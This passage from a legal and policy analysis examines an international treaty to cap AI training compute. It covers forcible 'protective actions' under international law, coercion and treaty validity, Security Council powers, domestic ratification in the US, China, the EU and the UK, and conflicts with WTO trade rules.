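4. A party may therefore act on credible evidence that any state or group, inside or outside the agreement, is conducting or about to begin activities aimed at superintelligence that violate its main articles.

These interventions, which the draft calls Protective Actions, include cyber sabotage, chip seizures and military strikes on AI hardware. Except in emergencies, a party must first try other measures, such as sanctions, visa bans or an appeal to the UN Security Council. It must publish its reasons, act proportionately and stop when the threat ends, and it may not use the action to annex territory or change a government. Other parties promise not to retaliate. The Executive Council reviews each action, but since it works by consensus, the United States or China could presumably block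 a finding against itself.

A state cannot violate a treaty it never joined, so the fourth step already applies the agreement's limits to states that have not accepted them. In its earlier version, MIRI went further and presumed that any unauthorised training above that version's limits was aimed at superintelligence. A non-party that trained a new model on the scale of DeepSeek-R1 would then have been a possible target.

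Article 2(4) of the UN Charter prohibits the threat or use of force against other states. The two generally accepted exceptions are action authorised by the Security Council and self-defence "if an armed attack occurs", the wording of Article 51. Some governments and lawyers take those words literally. Others accept anticipatory self-defence, the use of force before an imminent attack. They often rely on a test that US Secretary of State Daniel Webster formulated after British forces destroyed the steamer *Caroline* in 1837, which requires the need for self-defence to be "instant, overwhelming, leaving no choice of means, and no moment for deliberation". The International Court of Justice has left the question open. In 2002 the United States claimed a broader right to act even when the time and place of an attack were uncertain, a claim most states have not accepted.

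Article XII would fail under the literal reading and probably under Webster's test too. Webster required an imminent attack, but the draft requires only imminent work on superintelligence. A government that trains a dangerous model is not attacking anyone, and it may believe the model is safe.

Scher and colleagues reply that states will protect themselves regardless of a treaty's terms. They argue that stating the consequences openly strengthens deterrence and lets the agreement set limits on abuse. Their precedents include the Stuxnet cyberattack on Iran's centrifuges, the Israeli and American strikes on Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025, and the bombing of Iraq in 1998. These cases show that states use force this way, but not that it is lawful. They omit Israel's destruction of an Iraqi reactor in 1981, which the Security Council unanimously condemned as a violation of the UN Charter.

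Their better argument is that if superintelligence could kill everyone, waiting for an armed attack would leave nobody to exercise the right of self-defence. MIRI's earlier draft compares an outsider creating a single superintelligence to a mass thermonuclear exchange. Anyone who accepts that comparison has a strong moral case for acting early, but a non-party is likely to dispute it, and Article XII lets each party judge the evidence for itself before it acts. In 2004, a UN panel on security threats considered a similar argument about terrorists with nuclear weapons and concluded that a state with good evidence for preventive force should take that evidence to the Security Council.

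A further problem is that the promise not to treat a Protective Action as aggression binds only the parties. States can give up some of their own rights by treaty, but not the rights of states outside it. By joining, the United States would promise not to retaliate for a measured Chinese strike on an American data centre that was breaking the rules. If a strike on a non-party were unlawful, that state could defend itself and ask its allies to help.

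Article XII could invalidate the compute cap. Under Article 53 of the Vienna Convention, a treaty is void if it conflicts with a peremptory norm, a rule from which states may never depart. The ban on aggression is widely regarded as one. Article 44 of the Convention does not allow the conflicting provision to be removed in such a case, so the whole agreement would be void. A court would probably try to avoid that result by reading Article XII as consistent with the Charter. The drafters could remove the risk by replacing the article with a sentence preserving each state's existing right of self-defence, but this would weaken the deterrence they want.

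Sabotage that falls short of force is also hard to justify. A state may answer another's breach with countermeasures, which are otherwise unlawful acts meant to bring the other state back into compliance. A non-party cannot breach the agreement, so the parties would have to show that it had broken another duty, such as the general duty to prevent activities on its territory from seriously harming other states.

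### When pressure voids consent

Pressure may persuade a reluctant state to join, but under Article 52 of the Vienna Convention, a treaty is void if it was brought about by the threat or use of force in violation of the UN Charter's principles. For centuries before this rule, a treaty signed under threat of invasion was binding. Rasmussen (2025), in *Lawful Ends to Unlawful Wars*, traces the change to the 1928 pact that outlawed war, Japan's seizure of Manchuria three years later, and the 1938 Munich Agreement, under which Czechoslovakia had to give up territory to Germany. Rasmussen argues that the rule is meant both to protect the victim's consent and to reduce what aggressors gain.

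The MIRI draft comes close to conflicting with this rule. Scher and colleagues describe the ability to make and possess chips "without a protective response from other states" as an incentive to join. A protective response could be an air strike, so a state that joined reluctantly could later claim it did so under threat of force.

A state claiming it was coerced into joining would have to show that the threat was unlawful and caused it to join, which is difficult when governments have several reasons for what they do. Opinio Juris' *Bombs for Bargains* (2026), which discusses a possible agreement between Iran and the United States, points out that states often negotiate under severe inequality or during armed conflict. This makes it hard to decide when pressure becomes coercion in the legal sense.

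A successful claim could be disruptive even years later. A state can lose the right to challenge a treaty for fraud or error if it keeps acting as if the treaty were valid, but the Vienna Convention has no such rule for coercion by force. If a coerced state had surrendered its chips, it could ask the states responsible to restore its earlier position as far as possible. The cap would normally remain valid among the other parties.

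Ding (2026) reports in *Unequal Treaties Revisited* that most lawyers read "force" in Article 52 as armed force only, which excludes economic pressure. During the drafting, many developing countries wanted the term to cover economic and political pressure, but Western states opposed this. Nineteen states proposed an amendment to include such pressure, then withdrew it. As a compromise, the United Nations Conference on the Law of Treaties adopted the *Declaration on the Prohibition of Military, Political or Economic Coercion*, which condemns pressure "in any form" to make a state conclude a treaty. Just Security, an online law and policy journal, describes the declaration as non-binding.

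Later practice has done little to support the developing countries' view. Brosche observed in *The Arab Oil Embargo and United States Pressure Against Chile* that many states had used economic warfare since 1945. Ding cites the American trade agreements with Malaysia and Cambodia announced in October 2025, which offered relief from American trade restrictions in return for alignment with American policy towards China. Cambodia also promised not to challenge certain American tax measures at the World Trade Organization, with almost no matching promise from the United States. Ding sees a growing gap between the law's narrow idea of coercion and how powerful states now apply pressure.

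On the prevailing view, a threat to cut off a country's chips would not void its consent to a compute cap. The objection to such threats is mainly political. A government that joined to end an embargo could tell its voters that the agreement had been forced on the country, and a later government could use this as a reason to leave.

### Binding states through the Security Council

The Security Council can impose obligations on states that have not individually agreed to them, because all UN members promise in Article 25 of the Charter to carry out its decisions. Once the Council finds a threat to the peace, it can require sanctions or authorise force under Chapter VII. Force it authorises is lawful, so Article 52 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties would not void an agreement reached under that pressure.

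The Council usually deals with particular crises, but it has twice imposed broad and lasting duties that resemble legislation. Resolution 1373, adopted unanimously 17 days after the attacks of 11 September 2001, required every state to criminalise the financing of terrorism and freeze terrorists' assets. Resolution 1540, also adopted unanimously, in 2004, required every state to prohibit private groups from acquiring nuclear, chemical or biological weapons and to control exports of related materials.

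A resolution on training compute could similarly require every state to license training above a threshold and to control chip exports. This would be much faster than waiting for ratifications, and it would cover companies in states that refused to join a treaty. But Resolution 1540 is an incomplete model. Its main prohibitions concern private groups and leave governments' own weapons programmes to existing treaties, so a close copy would not restrict a state's own laboratories. It also requires "appropriate effective" laws but specifies little of their content, and states have implemented it unevenly. A compute resolution would need to set an exact threshold or name a body that could set one.

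A Security Council resolution needs nine of fifteen votes and no veto from a permanent member. Even if the United States and China agreed, Russia, Britain or France could block it. Each permanent member can also veto measures against itself or any state it chooses to shield. Smaller countries would have good reason to complain about rules that could never be imposed on the countries that wrote them.

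Many governments raised this kind of objection to Resolution 1540. India, which was not on the Council, said it would not accept obligations from treaties it had not joined. Critics argue that the Charter gave the Council power to respond to specific dangers, not to write general laws, and that writing such laws bypasses national parliaments. Defenders answer that every member accepted the Council's authority when it joined the UN, and that the Charter does not limit threats to the peace to events in one place. The defenders probably have the better reading of the Charter, but the critics have a stronger point about legitimacy, since ten of the Council's fifteen members change regularly and most states have no seat at any given time.

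The Security Council can also act against a single state, which raises fewer objections. In 2006 it demanded that Iran suspend uranium enrichment, although the Non-Proliferation Treaty does not prohibit enrichment for peaceful purposes. It could likewise order a particular country to halt a training run. A binding order might not stop the run, however, since Iran continued to enrich uranium despite the Council's demand.

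### The debate over consent

Legal scholars disagree about whether international law should depend so heavily on consent. In *Against Consent* (2012), Andrew Guzman argued that requiring consent gives every state a veto over changes to its own obligations, which protects the status quo and blocks solutions to shared problems. He wanted to keep consent as the usual rule but make greater use of institutions that can act without everyone's agreement. His argument fits a compute cap well, because a single holdout could defeat the cap.

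Laurence Helfer's *Nonconsensual International Lawmaking* (2008) documents a number of cases in which states were bound by rules they had not accepted, including the Security Council's counter-terrorism rules. These cases make it harder to dismiss binding states without their consent as a fantasy. The paper also draws attention to how governments respond to such rules, which can include resisting them or leaving the institution that made them.

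Nico Krisch was more wary of where this leads. In *The Decay of Consent* (2014), he found that pressure to solve global problems had often moved decisions out of formal international law and into informal or unilateral action, where powerful states have more control. The MIRI draft is a formal agreement, but it treats outsiders in much the same way. Two governments would set the rules and then use their control over chips, and perhaps their armed forces, to extend them to everyone else.

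Guzman's argument is strongest against a state that wants others to limit their training for safety while it continues its own. A government might also refuse because it thinks the danger is exaggerated, or because it does not trust the two countries in charge. Overriding a free rider is easier to justify than overriding a government that honestly disagrees, but the other parties may have trouble telling the two apart.

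## Approval inside each state

A government that wants a compute cap must also win approval at home, and its own legislature may be harder to persuade than foreign governments. The form of the agreement largely determines who must approve it, how long approval takes and how easily the next government can undo it. The forms that are quickest to conclude are also the easiest to abandon, though in the United States even the slowest form offers less protection against withdrawal than it appears to.

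### Four American forms

International lawyers call any binding agreement between states a treaty. American lawyers use the word only for an agreement that the president ratifies after two-thirds of the Senate approves it under Article II of the Constitution, as *International Law and Agreements* (Mulligan 2023) explains to members of Congress. Other binding agreements are called executive agreements, and they make up more than 90% of the total. The most relevant kinds here are congressional-executive agreements, which both houses of Congress authorise by ordinary legislation, and sole executive agreements, which rest on the president's own constitutional powers. Presidents can also make political commitments, which are not legally binding.

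| Form | Who must approve | Example | Who can end it for the United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article II treaty | Two-thirds of senators present, then the president | New START nuclear treaty, 2010 | In practice the president, though the power is disputed |
| Congressional-executive agreement | Both houses of Congress and the president | SALT I interim agreement on missiles, 1972 | The president, unless Congress has restricted this; Congress has also ordered terminations |
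| Sole executive agreement | The president | Vietnam peace agreement, 1973 | The president |
| Political commitment | The president | Iran nuclear deal, 2015 | The president |

If all 100 US senators vote, 34 can defeat a treaty. No party has held 67 seats since the 1960s, so a treaty needs votes from both parties. The Senate approved New START by 71 votes to 26, about eight months after President Obama signed it. It approved the Chemical Weapons Convention more than four years after the United States signed it, and in 1999 it rejected the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which only 48 senators supported.

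A compute cap has far less support than that. IANS's *US senators seek AI safety pact with China* (2026) reports that 17 Democratic senators urged President Trump to seek an AI safety agreement with China and to consider a mutual pause in development. Even if all 17 voted for a treaty capping compute, it would need 50 more votes.

The Senate can also attach conditions to its approval, and the president cannot ratify the treaty without accepting them. If the Senate insisted on exempting military data centres, for example, China would have to agree to the change. A treaty that prohibits reservations would prevent such an exemption, but senators who wanted it would have little choice but to vote no.

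A congressional-executive agreement needs only a majority in each house, although opponents in the Senate can usually force its supporters to find 60 votes to end debate. The United States joined the North American Free Trade Agreement (NAFTA) this way. Mulligan notes that no court has held that such agreements are fully interchangeable with treaties. When opponents challenged NAFTA because it had not been approved as a treaty, a federal appeals court declined to rule, calling the choice of form a political question. The Justice Department concluded, in an opinion reproduced on the Medical and Public Health Law Site, that Congress can authorise the president to change American obligations substantially under an existing treaty, even one on arms control.

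The best precedent for using this form for a compute cap is from May 1972, when President Nixon signed two arms agreements with the Soviet Union on the same day. The permanent limits on missile defences went to the Senate as a treaty. The limits on offensive missiles were a five-year stopgap while negotiations continued, and they went to both houses of Congress, which approved them by the end of September. Congress could approve a temporary compute cap the same way.

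The House of Representatives would probably have a say whatever form the agreement took. American courts cannot enforce many treaty provisions until Congress passes legislation, and a ban on private training runs would need penalties, enforcement powers and money for inspectors. A treaty could therefore require the votes of 67 senators and then an ordinary law, whereas a single bill could both approve and implement a congressional-executive agreement. The argument for a treaty is that a two-thirds vote shows support in both parties, which might reassure China that the agreement would survive an election.

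A sole executive agreement would be much quicker, but the president's own powers probably aren't broad enough. Presidents have used such agreements to settle claims against foreign governments and to end American participation in a war. As commander in chief, the president could perhaps promise to stop the military's AI training runs, but would need authority from Congress to stop a private company's. Mulligan adds that if Congress opposed an agreement and the president's authority were unclear, courts might not give effect to it.

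### Whether a cap limits armaments

An American law on arms control, 22 U.S.C. 2573, could also restrict the form an agreement can take. According to the official text in govinfo's *Foreign Relations and Intercourse*, no action under that law "or any other Act" may oblige the United States to limit its armed forces or armaments "in a militarily significant manner", except through a treaty or further legislation by Congress. Before 1994 the rule covered any such limit, however minor.

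A cap on only civilian training would probably fall outside the rule. An AI model that writes software or answers questions is not an armament in any ordinary sense, even if an army could use it. Section 2576 of the same law supports this reading because it lists "technology with potential military application" separately from armaments.

A cap that covered military training, as Miotti's draft would, is a harder case. It would stop the Pentagon from building some systems it might want for targeting or cyber operations. An administration that considers AI decisive in future wars would struggle to deny that this limit is militarily significant. Its lawyers could still argue that a computation is not a weapon, or that an agreement resting only on the president's constitutional powers is not an action under any "Act". A political commitment would probably fall outside the rule because it creates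 no legal obligation.

The Senate has taken a stricter position than the law requires. When it approved the treaty on conventional forces in Europe in 1991 and the Chemical Weapons Convention in 1997, it declared that it would consider militarily significant limits only as Article II treaties. These declarations only express the Senate's position, so they would probably not stop a later Congress from approving a compute cap by ordinary law, though senators who opposed the cap would cite them.

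In practice, the law is mainly an obstacle when the president acts alone to make a binding agreement that covers the military. Even then, its force may depend on politics, because challengers to executive agreements often cannot show the personal injury that American courts require to hear a case.

### Political commitments and the duty to report them

In November, the United States and nine partners, including Japan, South Korea and the United Arab Emirates, signed a political declaration on AI supply chains that promises joint work against the theft and smuggling of sensitive AI technology, according to VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026). Political declarations work well when governments can keep their promises with the powers they already have. Two governments could, for example, use one to agree to exchange information about tests of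 new models. But an arrangement that is announced quickly may still take time to start. The US-China channel for AI incidents, announced in September, was still not operating in mid-November.

American presidents claim the power to make non-binding commitments without Congress, but since 2023 they have had to report many of them. The Congressional Research Service's *International Agreements and Non-binding Instruments* (2026) explains that each month the State Department must send congressional leaders and the two foreign affairs committees the texts of non-binding instruments signed the previous month, with the legal authority for each. It must also publish many of them at least every 120 days. The duty applies if an instrument could significantly affect foreign policy, or if the chair or senior minority member of either committee asks about it in writing.

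The law has two gaps that matter for AI. It exempts instruments made under the authority of the Defense Department or the intelligence agencies. And although it requires officials to write down binding oral agreements, it has no clear equivalent for oral political commitments. The understanding on military AI that Treasury Secretary Bessent described in November could fall into either gap.

Compliance has also been patchy. In June 2026, the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, recommended more timely and complete reporting. The publisher of Lawfare, an online publication on national security law, has sued over late and missing texts, and in August a federal judge allowed the case to proceed. Reporting does not give Congress a vote, so it is a poor substitute for approval.

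### What happened to the Iran nuclear deal

The 2015 Iran nuclear deal was an arms control agreement made as a political commitment. Iran accepted limits on its nuclear programme in return for relief from sanctions. The other participants were the United States, China, Russia, Britain, France, Germany and the European Union. When a congressman asked why the deal was not a treaty, US Secretary of State John Kerry replied that it had become impossible to get treaties through the Senate.

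Congress had already passed a law to review any nuclear deal with Iran. Asharq Al-Awsat's *اتفاق إيران في مرمى «الكونغرس»* reports that 98 senators and 400 members of the House voted for it. The president must submit a deal within five days and cannot ease sanctions during the review, which can last up to 60 days. The deal does not need Congress's approval, but Congress can vote to block it, and the president can veto that vote.

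Under the review law, 34 senators can save a deal by sustaining the president's veto, whereas the same number can defeat a treaty. Obama did not need the veto in 2015 because only 58 senators voted to end debate on a resolution against the deal, two short of the number required. The deal took effect although most senators opposed it, and the main sanctions relief began in January 2016, six months after the negotiators finished.

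The United States could leave the Iran nuclear deal as easily as it had joined, because no legislature had to approve. In May 2018 President Trump announced that the country was withdrawing and would reimpose its sanctions. Iran kept to the main limits for about another year and then began to exceed them.

The most durable part of the Iran nuclear deal was snapback, a procedure the UN Security Council had adopted in a separate resolution. Any participant could complain that another was seriously failing to perform. The Council then had 30 days to pass a resolution continuing the relief from UN sanctions, or the old sanctions would return. A permanent member could veto that resolution and so bring the sanctions back alone. The United States tried to use snapback in 2020, but most of the Council held that it had lost the right by leaving the deal. Britain, France and Germany triggered it in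 August 2025, and the sanctions returned a month later. Russia and China called the move legally invalid, so enforcement was bound to be uneven.

A procedure like the snapback in the Iran nuclear deal could restore chip export controls against a country that broke a compute cap. But snapback protected only the countries that had given Iran sanctions relief. When the United States left the deal, Iran's main remedy was to stop complying. China took part in that deal and is unlikely to accept a compute cap on such terms. It would probably want a penalty that also applied if the United States left.

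The United States again used a political commitment with Iran in 2026. Trump signed an interim memorandum to end the war between the two countries on 17 June, and the White House gave Congress the text the next day, according to The News International's *Text of interim US-Iran agreement sent to Congress* (2026). The State Department later reported the memorandum as non-binding. Even so, it included a promise of Treasury waivers for Iranian oil exports from the moment of signing, while leaving the main nuclear questions for 60 days of further talks, according to Mondaq's *Emerging U.S. Iran Memorandum Of Understanding* (2026).

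Lawmakers disagreed about whether the 2015 review law applied to the memorandum. Jewish Insider's *Some senators say Iran deal can skip Congress* (2026) quotes Republican senators who considered it exempt because they saw it as a template for further negotiations. Senator Tim Kaine, a Democrat who helped write the law, thought the answer depended on whether the text contained nuclear commitments. A president could similarly split a compute agreement into an interim and a final text, and begin carrying out the interim text before Congress had reviewed the final one. To prevent that, Congress could pass a review law for AI agreements that expressly covered interim texts. The 2015 law already covers non-binding commitments.

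### Who can take the United States out

A president may be able to withdraw unilaterally even from a treaty. The Constitution has a procedure for making treaties but none for ending them. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Separation of Powers and NATO Withdrawal* (2026), presidents and Congress often shared the decision in the nineteenth century, but by the late twentieth century presidents usually acted alone.

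The question reached the Supreme Court in *Goldwater v. Carter* in 1979. President Carter had ended the defence treaty with Taiwan to establish relations with China, and Senator Barry Goldwater and other members of Congress sued. The Court ordered the case dismissed without deciding who was right. Four justices called the matter a political question, and later courts have also avoided deciding it.

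Congress and the executive branch have since taken firmer positions on who can withdraw from a treaty. In 2020 the Justice Department claimed that Congress cannot place any limits on the president's power to withdraw. The same year, Trump gave notice of withdrawal from the Treaty on Open Skies, which permits observation flights, without giving Congress the 120 days' warning that a 2019 law required. In 2023 Congress passed its first law forbidding a president to withdraw from a treaty unilaterally, but it covers only NATO. The Congressional Research Service thinks courts may now be less willing to call such a dispute a political question, though it might still be hard to find someone with the right to sue.

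Harold Koh, a former State Department legal adviser whom Lawfare cites as a critic of unilateral withdrawal, argues for a "mirror image" rule, under which leaving an agreement should require as much participation by Congress as joining it did. Practice has not followed this rule. E&E News' *Trump erased the Senate’s 1992 vote on a climate treaty* describes Trump's decision to leave the UN climate convention by giving one year's notice, 34 years after the Senate approved it.

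Congress could copy the NATO clause into any law approving a compute cap. A more reliable safeguard would be a domestic ban on training above the cap, written to remain law until Congress repealed it, even if a president withdrew from the agreement. But Congress might refuse to pass such a ban, because after a withdrawal it would hold American companies to a limit that Chinese companies might no longer face.

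### China

China's State Council, the cabinet led by the premier, concludes treaties. The Standing Committee of the National People's Congress decides whether to ratify the important ones, and the president then carries out its decision. The committee has about 170 members and acts for the full legislature between annual sessions.

Under a 1990 Chinese law, the Standing Committee decides on political treaties, agreements that conflict with existing domestic law, and any agreement that the parties have made subject to ratification. The State Council can approve less important agreements, and ministries can conclude routine ones. A binding compute cap would almost certainly go to the Standing Committee, and a ratification clause would remove any doubt. An agreement to exchange technical information might need only the State Council. The military would also matter, because it answers to the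 Central Military Commission, which Xi chairs, rather than to the State Council.

The Communist Party's leadership effectively decides before the Standing Committee of the National People's Congress votes. If Xi wanted a cap, China could ratify it very quickly. When China has doubts about a treaty, it tends to delay ratification. It signed the nuclear test-ban treaty in 1996 and the UN covenant on civil and political rights in 1998, and has ratified neither.

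The Paris Agreement shows the difference between the two systems. The Standing Committee ratified it in September 2016, on the same day that Xi and Obama formally joined it together. Obama treated it as an executive agreement and did not ask Congress to approve it. The United States has since left twice, while China has stayed in. This record may make China's commitments look more stable, but outsiders can learn little from a Standing Committee vote about whether laboratories and the military will comply, whereas they can at least learn from a US Senate debate who opposes an agreement.

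### The European Union and the United Kingdom

In the European Union, approval depends first on whether the EU or its 27 member states have the power to make the agreement. Trade policy is an exclusive EU power, so member states cannot make trade agreements of their own. The EU and its members share power over the internal market, and national security remains with each member state. When an agreement falls partly under the EU's powers and partly under the members', it is called a mixed agreement, and both may have to join.

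An agreement that the EU makes alone usually needs a qualified majority in the Council, where national ministers vote, and often the consent of the European Parliament. A qualified majority is at least 15 of the 27 member states, representing at least 65% of the EU's population. A mixed agreement, which the member states also join, needs each state's approval under its own procedure as well. In 2016 the Belgian region of Wallonia, with about 3.6 million people, held up the signing of the EU's trade agreement with Canada. Most of that agreement has applied provisionally since 2017, but about ten member states had still not ratified it in 2025.

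The EU avoided this problem with the Council of Europe's AI convention. The Council of Europe is a separate human rights organisation with 46 members, and its convention is the first binding international treaty on AI. The European Commission signed it on behalf of the EU alone in September 2024. The Commission reasoned that the EU would carry out the convention through its own AI Act, and that the EU has exclusive power over agreements that could affect its common rules. The convention also excludes national defence and does not require states to apply it to activities that protect national security.

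That reasoning would probably let the EU accept the civilian part of a compute cap on its own, since the AI Act already regulates large models. The Act does not cover military systems, so a cap on military training would need the member states' consent. Negotiators could put the military part in a separate agreement. The EU similarly split a planned deal with Singapore after its highest court ruled in 2017 that parts of it needed the member states' approval. The trade agreement took effect in 2019, while the investment agreement had to wait for national ratifications. A long delay for the military part of a compute cap would leave the limits that concern other governments most without legal force.

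In the United Kingdom, the government can make political commitments without a parliamentary vote, but it must normally place a treaty before Parliament for 21 sitting days before ratifying it. The House of Commons can repeatedly delay ratification by voting against it, but has not yet done so. British courts do not enforce a treaty until Parliament passes legislation to implement it, so a cap on private training would probably need an Act. A government with a solid majority could pass one fairly quickly.

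### The companies

None of these procedures requires AI companies to agree, because treaties bind states, which then regulate companies through domestic law. But companies hold the records of training runs, employ the people who understand them and run many of the data centres that inspectors would visit. A company that opposed an agreement could lobby legislators to reject it, challenge the rules or delay inspections in court. In the United States, inspectors enforcing the Chemical Weapons Convention need a warrant if a company refuses them entry, and the government would probably have to pay for any chips it seized.

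Industry has helped some earlier agreements and hindered others. American chemical manufacturers helped design the inspections for the Chemical Weapons Convention and lobbied the Senate to approve it. Pharmaceutical companies worried that inspections under a proposed protocol on biological weapons would expose their trade secrets, and the United States rejected that protocol in 2001.

The companies' statements in 2026 show some willingness to cooperate. On 29 September, executives from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI signed a White House accord on AI safety. According to IANS's *US AI primacy strategy faces oversight gap*, the one-page accord calls for each company to maintain internal controls, a safety team, independent audits or evaluations, and a board committee. It creates no enforceable federal duties and does not limit training compute, but audits could still produce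 records and working habits that a later inspection system would need.

American executives' calls in September to pace frontier development are better evidence of support for slowing down, as is a November essay by Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer. VOA quotes him as writing that "we should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI" and calling for researchers to leave their "default path".

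A company that thinks the race is dangerous may still fear that slowing down alone would give a rival the lead, and it would risk breaking competition law if it agreed with rivals to slow down together. A legal cap on all companies would reduce both problems, so these statements give governments some reason to expect support for a common limit. They do not show that the companies would accept any particular figure, least of all one as low as 10^24 FLOP, and a cap would also reduce Nvidia's sales. An AI company lobbying senators for a cap low enough to stop its own next model would be much stronger evidence of support.

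## Conflicts with earlier treaties

A government that wants to join a compute cap may already have promised another state something the cap would forbid. Nearly every likely party has accepted trade rules that restrict export bans, and many have promised to protect foreign owners of data centres. International law's default rules for such conflicts work well when the same states have joined both treaties, but they cannot release a government from a promise to a state that stays outside the cap.

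### The rules for successive treaties

Lawyers can often resolve an inconsistency before they need any rule of priority. As *Successive Treaties*, a chapter by a former British Foreign Office lawyer, explains, one of the treaties may contain a clause that settles the matter, or it may be possible to read the two texts as compatible. The later treaty may also have ended or suspended the earlier one. Article 30 of the Vienna Convention covers the cases that remain, provided both treaties relate to "the same subject matter":

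- If one treaty states that it is subject to another, the other prevails.
- If all the parties to the earlier treaty have joined the later one, the earlier treaty applies only where it is compatible with the later one.
- If only some have joined the later treaty, the treaty that both members of a pair have joined governs relations between them. If both have joined both treaties, the later one prevails between them.

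Suppose state A signs a treaty promising to supply state C with 20,000 AI chips a year for five years. A year later, A and state B agree on a compute cap and promise to sell no chips to non-parties. C does not join.

The supply treaty is the only one that binds both A and C, so A must still deliver the chips to C. But A must also enforce the embargo it agreed with B, since the cap is the only treaty those two share. Both treaties are valid, and A cannot comply with both. If it ships the chips, it breaches its agreement with B. If it withholds them, C can demand delivery or compensation, and may be able to suspend its own obligations, such as a promise to sell A minerals.

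No general rule determines which promise A must keep, according to the International Law Commission's *Conclusions of the work of the Study Group on the Fragmentation* (2006). The Commission is a UN body of legal experts, and its conclusions are influential but not legally binding. An earlier draft, the Commission's *Fragmentation of International Law* (2006), stated that a state in A's position "will remain responsible" for breaking one of the treaties. The final version adds an exception if the states concerned agree otherwise. C could therefore release A from its promise, probably in return for something.

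If C later joined the cap, the conflict would almost disappear. The embargo would no longer apply to C, and the supply treaty would continue except where the cap overrode it, for instance by requiring the chips to go to monitored sites.

It is debatable whether these two treaties concern the same subject matter, since one is about trade and the other about safety. If the phrase is read narrowly, they do not, and Article 30 does not apply. The study behind the Commission's conclusions, finalised by Martti Koskenniemi, used a broader test based on whether performing one treaty would affect the performance of the other. Under that test, A's two promises clearly concern the same subject matter.

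Whether Article 30 applies makes little difference to C, because A must perform a treaty in force either way. It matters more when every state concerned has joined both treaties. The cap would then prevail on the broad reading because it is later, but neither treaty would have automatic priority on the narrow reading.

The International Law Commission found that the later-treaty rule is strongest when the two treaties pursue similar objectives or have institutional links. If they belong to different branches of law, such as trade and human rights, the later one does not necessarily prevail, and states should try to carry out both without undermining other parties' substantive rights. The United States and China therefore could not assume that a compute cap would override trade law just because it was newer.

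Scholefield and colleagues describe a proposal by the legal researchers José Jaime Villalobos and Matthijs Maas for a framework convention, a broad treaty to which states later add detailed protocols. Villalobos and Maas warn that separate treaties on separate AI issues could fragment the law. The International Law Commission's draft gave framework treaties and the treaties that implement them as the typical case in which the later text should prevail. A compute cap written as a protocol would therefore fit more easily with other AI agreements under the same framework, but being a protocol would not help it fit with trade or investment treaties.

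### Compatible readings and the UN Charter

Courts and governments start by presuming that rules do not conflict. When several rules bear on one issue, courts and governments should interpret them as compatible as far as possible. For example, if the supply treaty allowed A to attach security conditions and the embargo had an exception for monitored sites, A could comply with both by delivering C's chips to a data centre under inspection. But interpretation cannot resolve every conflict, because a promise to deliver chips cannot plausibly be read as permission to withhold them.

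Under Article 103 of the UN Charter, a member's obligations under the Charter do prevail over its obligations under any other treaty. The International Law Commission confirms that this extends to binding decisions of the Security Council. If the Council ordered an embargo on C, A would have to stop its deliveries. The supply treaty would remain valid but would not apply to the extent of the conflict, so deliveries could presumably resume if the Council lifted the embargo.

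This rule worked against Libya in 1992. Libya argued that a 1971 treaty on aviation security let it try two suspects in the Lockerbie airliner bombing in its own courts instead of surrendering them. The Security Council had ordered Libya to comply with demands for their surrender, and the International Court of Justice refused to protect Libya's claimed treaty rights because the Council's order appeared to prevail over the treaty.

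A compute cap would not gain this priority by referring to peace and security in its preamble. It would need a binding Council decision.

### Trade law

The World Trade Organization (WTO) has 166 members, including the United States, China, Taiwan and the EU. Its main agreement on goods, the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), generally prohibits bans and quotas on exports and requires members to treat each other's trade equally. An embargo on chip exports to non-parties would violate both rules unless an exception applied. Scholefield and colleagues describe a proposal by Robert Trager and others for states to restrict trade in AI products with countries that fail an international certification. Those restrictions would face the same objection.

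Members have enforced the rule on exports against a major power. In 2014 China lost a case over its export quotas on rare earths, metals used in electronics and magnets, and removed the quotas the following year.

The obvious defence is GATT's security exception. It allows a member to take action "which it considers necessary" for its essential security interests in certain circumstances, including trade that supplies a military establishment and a "war or other emergency in international relations". The United States has long argued that each member decides for itself whether the exception applies. WTO panels have disagreed:

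- In 2019 the first panel to interpret the exception held that it could review whether an emergency existed. It found one between Russia and Ukraine, and accepted Russia's restrictions on Ukrainian goods in transit.
- In 2020 a panel accepted that Saudi Arabia's break with Qatar was an emergency. It excused measures that kept a Qatari broadcaster from using Saudi lawyers, but not the failure to prosecute a pirate channel, because that had no plausible connection to Saudi security.
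- In 2022 panels rejected the American defence of tariffs on steel and aluminium, and of a rule that goods from Hong Kong carry the label "China". They required an emergency of great gravity, comparable to war in its effect on international relations or close to a breakdown in them.

Under these rulings, the exception fits an embargo on one defiant state much better than a general embargo on non-parties. If a government raced to build superintelligence over its neighbours' objections, the resulting crisis might well qualify as an emergency. The exception probably would not cover an embargo on Brazil merely for not joining. The parties could argue that uncontrolled AI development is itself an emergency, but the panels looked for a breakdown in relations between states, which a dangerous technology does not necessarily cause.

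GATT also has an exception for measures necessary to protect human life or health, which may suit a compute cap better. It does not require an emergency, but a member using it must not discriminate arbitrarily between countries in the same situation. In 1998 the WTO's Appellate Body faulted an American ban on shrimp from countries without approved measures to protect sea turtles, partly because the United States had pressed other countries to adopt essentially the same programme as its own without considering whether different measures would work. The Appellate Body accepted the ban in 2001, after the United States had made the rules more flexible. An embargo would therefore be much easier to defend if it exempted non-parties that obeyed the cap in practice, which the MIRI draft does not do. The parties would still have to show that withholding chips was necessary, which would be hard while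 scientists disagree about the danger.

It is also unclear how much weight a WTO panel would give to the compute cap. Panels can hear only claims under WTO agreements, but which other law they may apply when deciding those claims is a separate question. *ILC Report on “Fragmentation” is Out and Favors Close WTO-International Law Link* (2006), a commentary on a trade law blog, welcomes the International Law Commission's support for this distinction and interprets its findings as favouring greater use of general international law in trade disputes.

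A WTO panel took a more restrictive approach the same year. In a dispute over genetically modified crops, the European Communities (the EU's name at the WTO at the time) cited a UN protocol on biosafety. The panel held that it did not have to take the protocol into account because not all WTO members had joined it. By that standard, a panel would not have to take a compute cap into account even if it had 100 parties.

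WTO law may restrain the United States less than these rulings imply. The Appellate Body has been unable to hear appeals since December 2019, because the United States blocked the appointment of new members. A government that loses before a panel can still file an appeal, which prevents the ruling from becoming binding because no one can hear it. The United States did this after its defeats in 2022. China has less freedom to do so, because it belongs to an interim appeal arrangement with the EU and other WTO members. Another member of that arrangement could get a binding decision on a Chinese chip embargo.

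### Claims by data-centre owners

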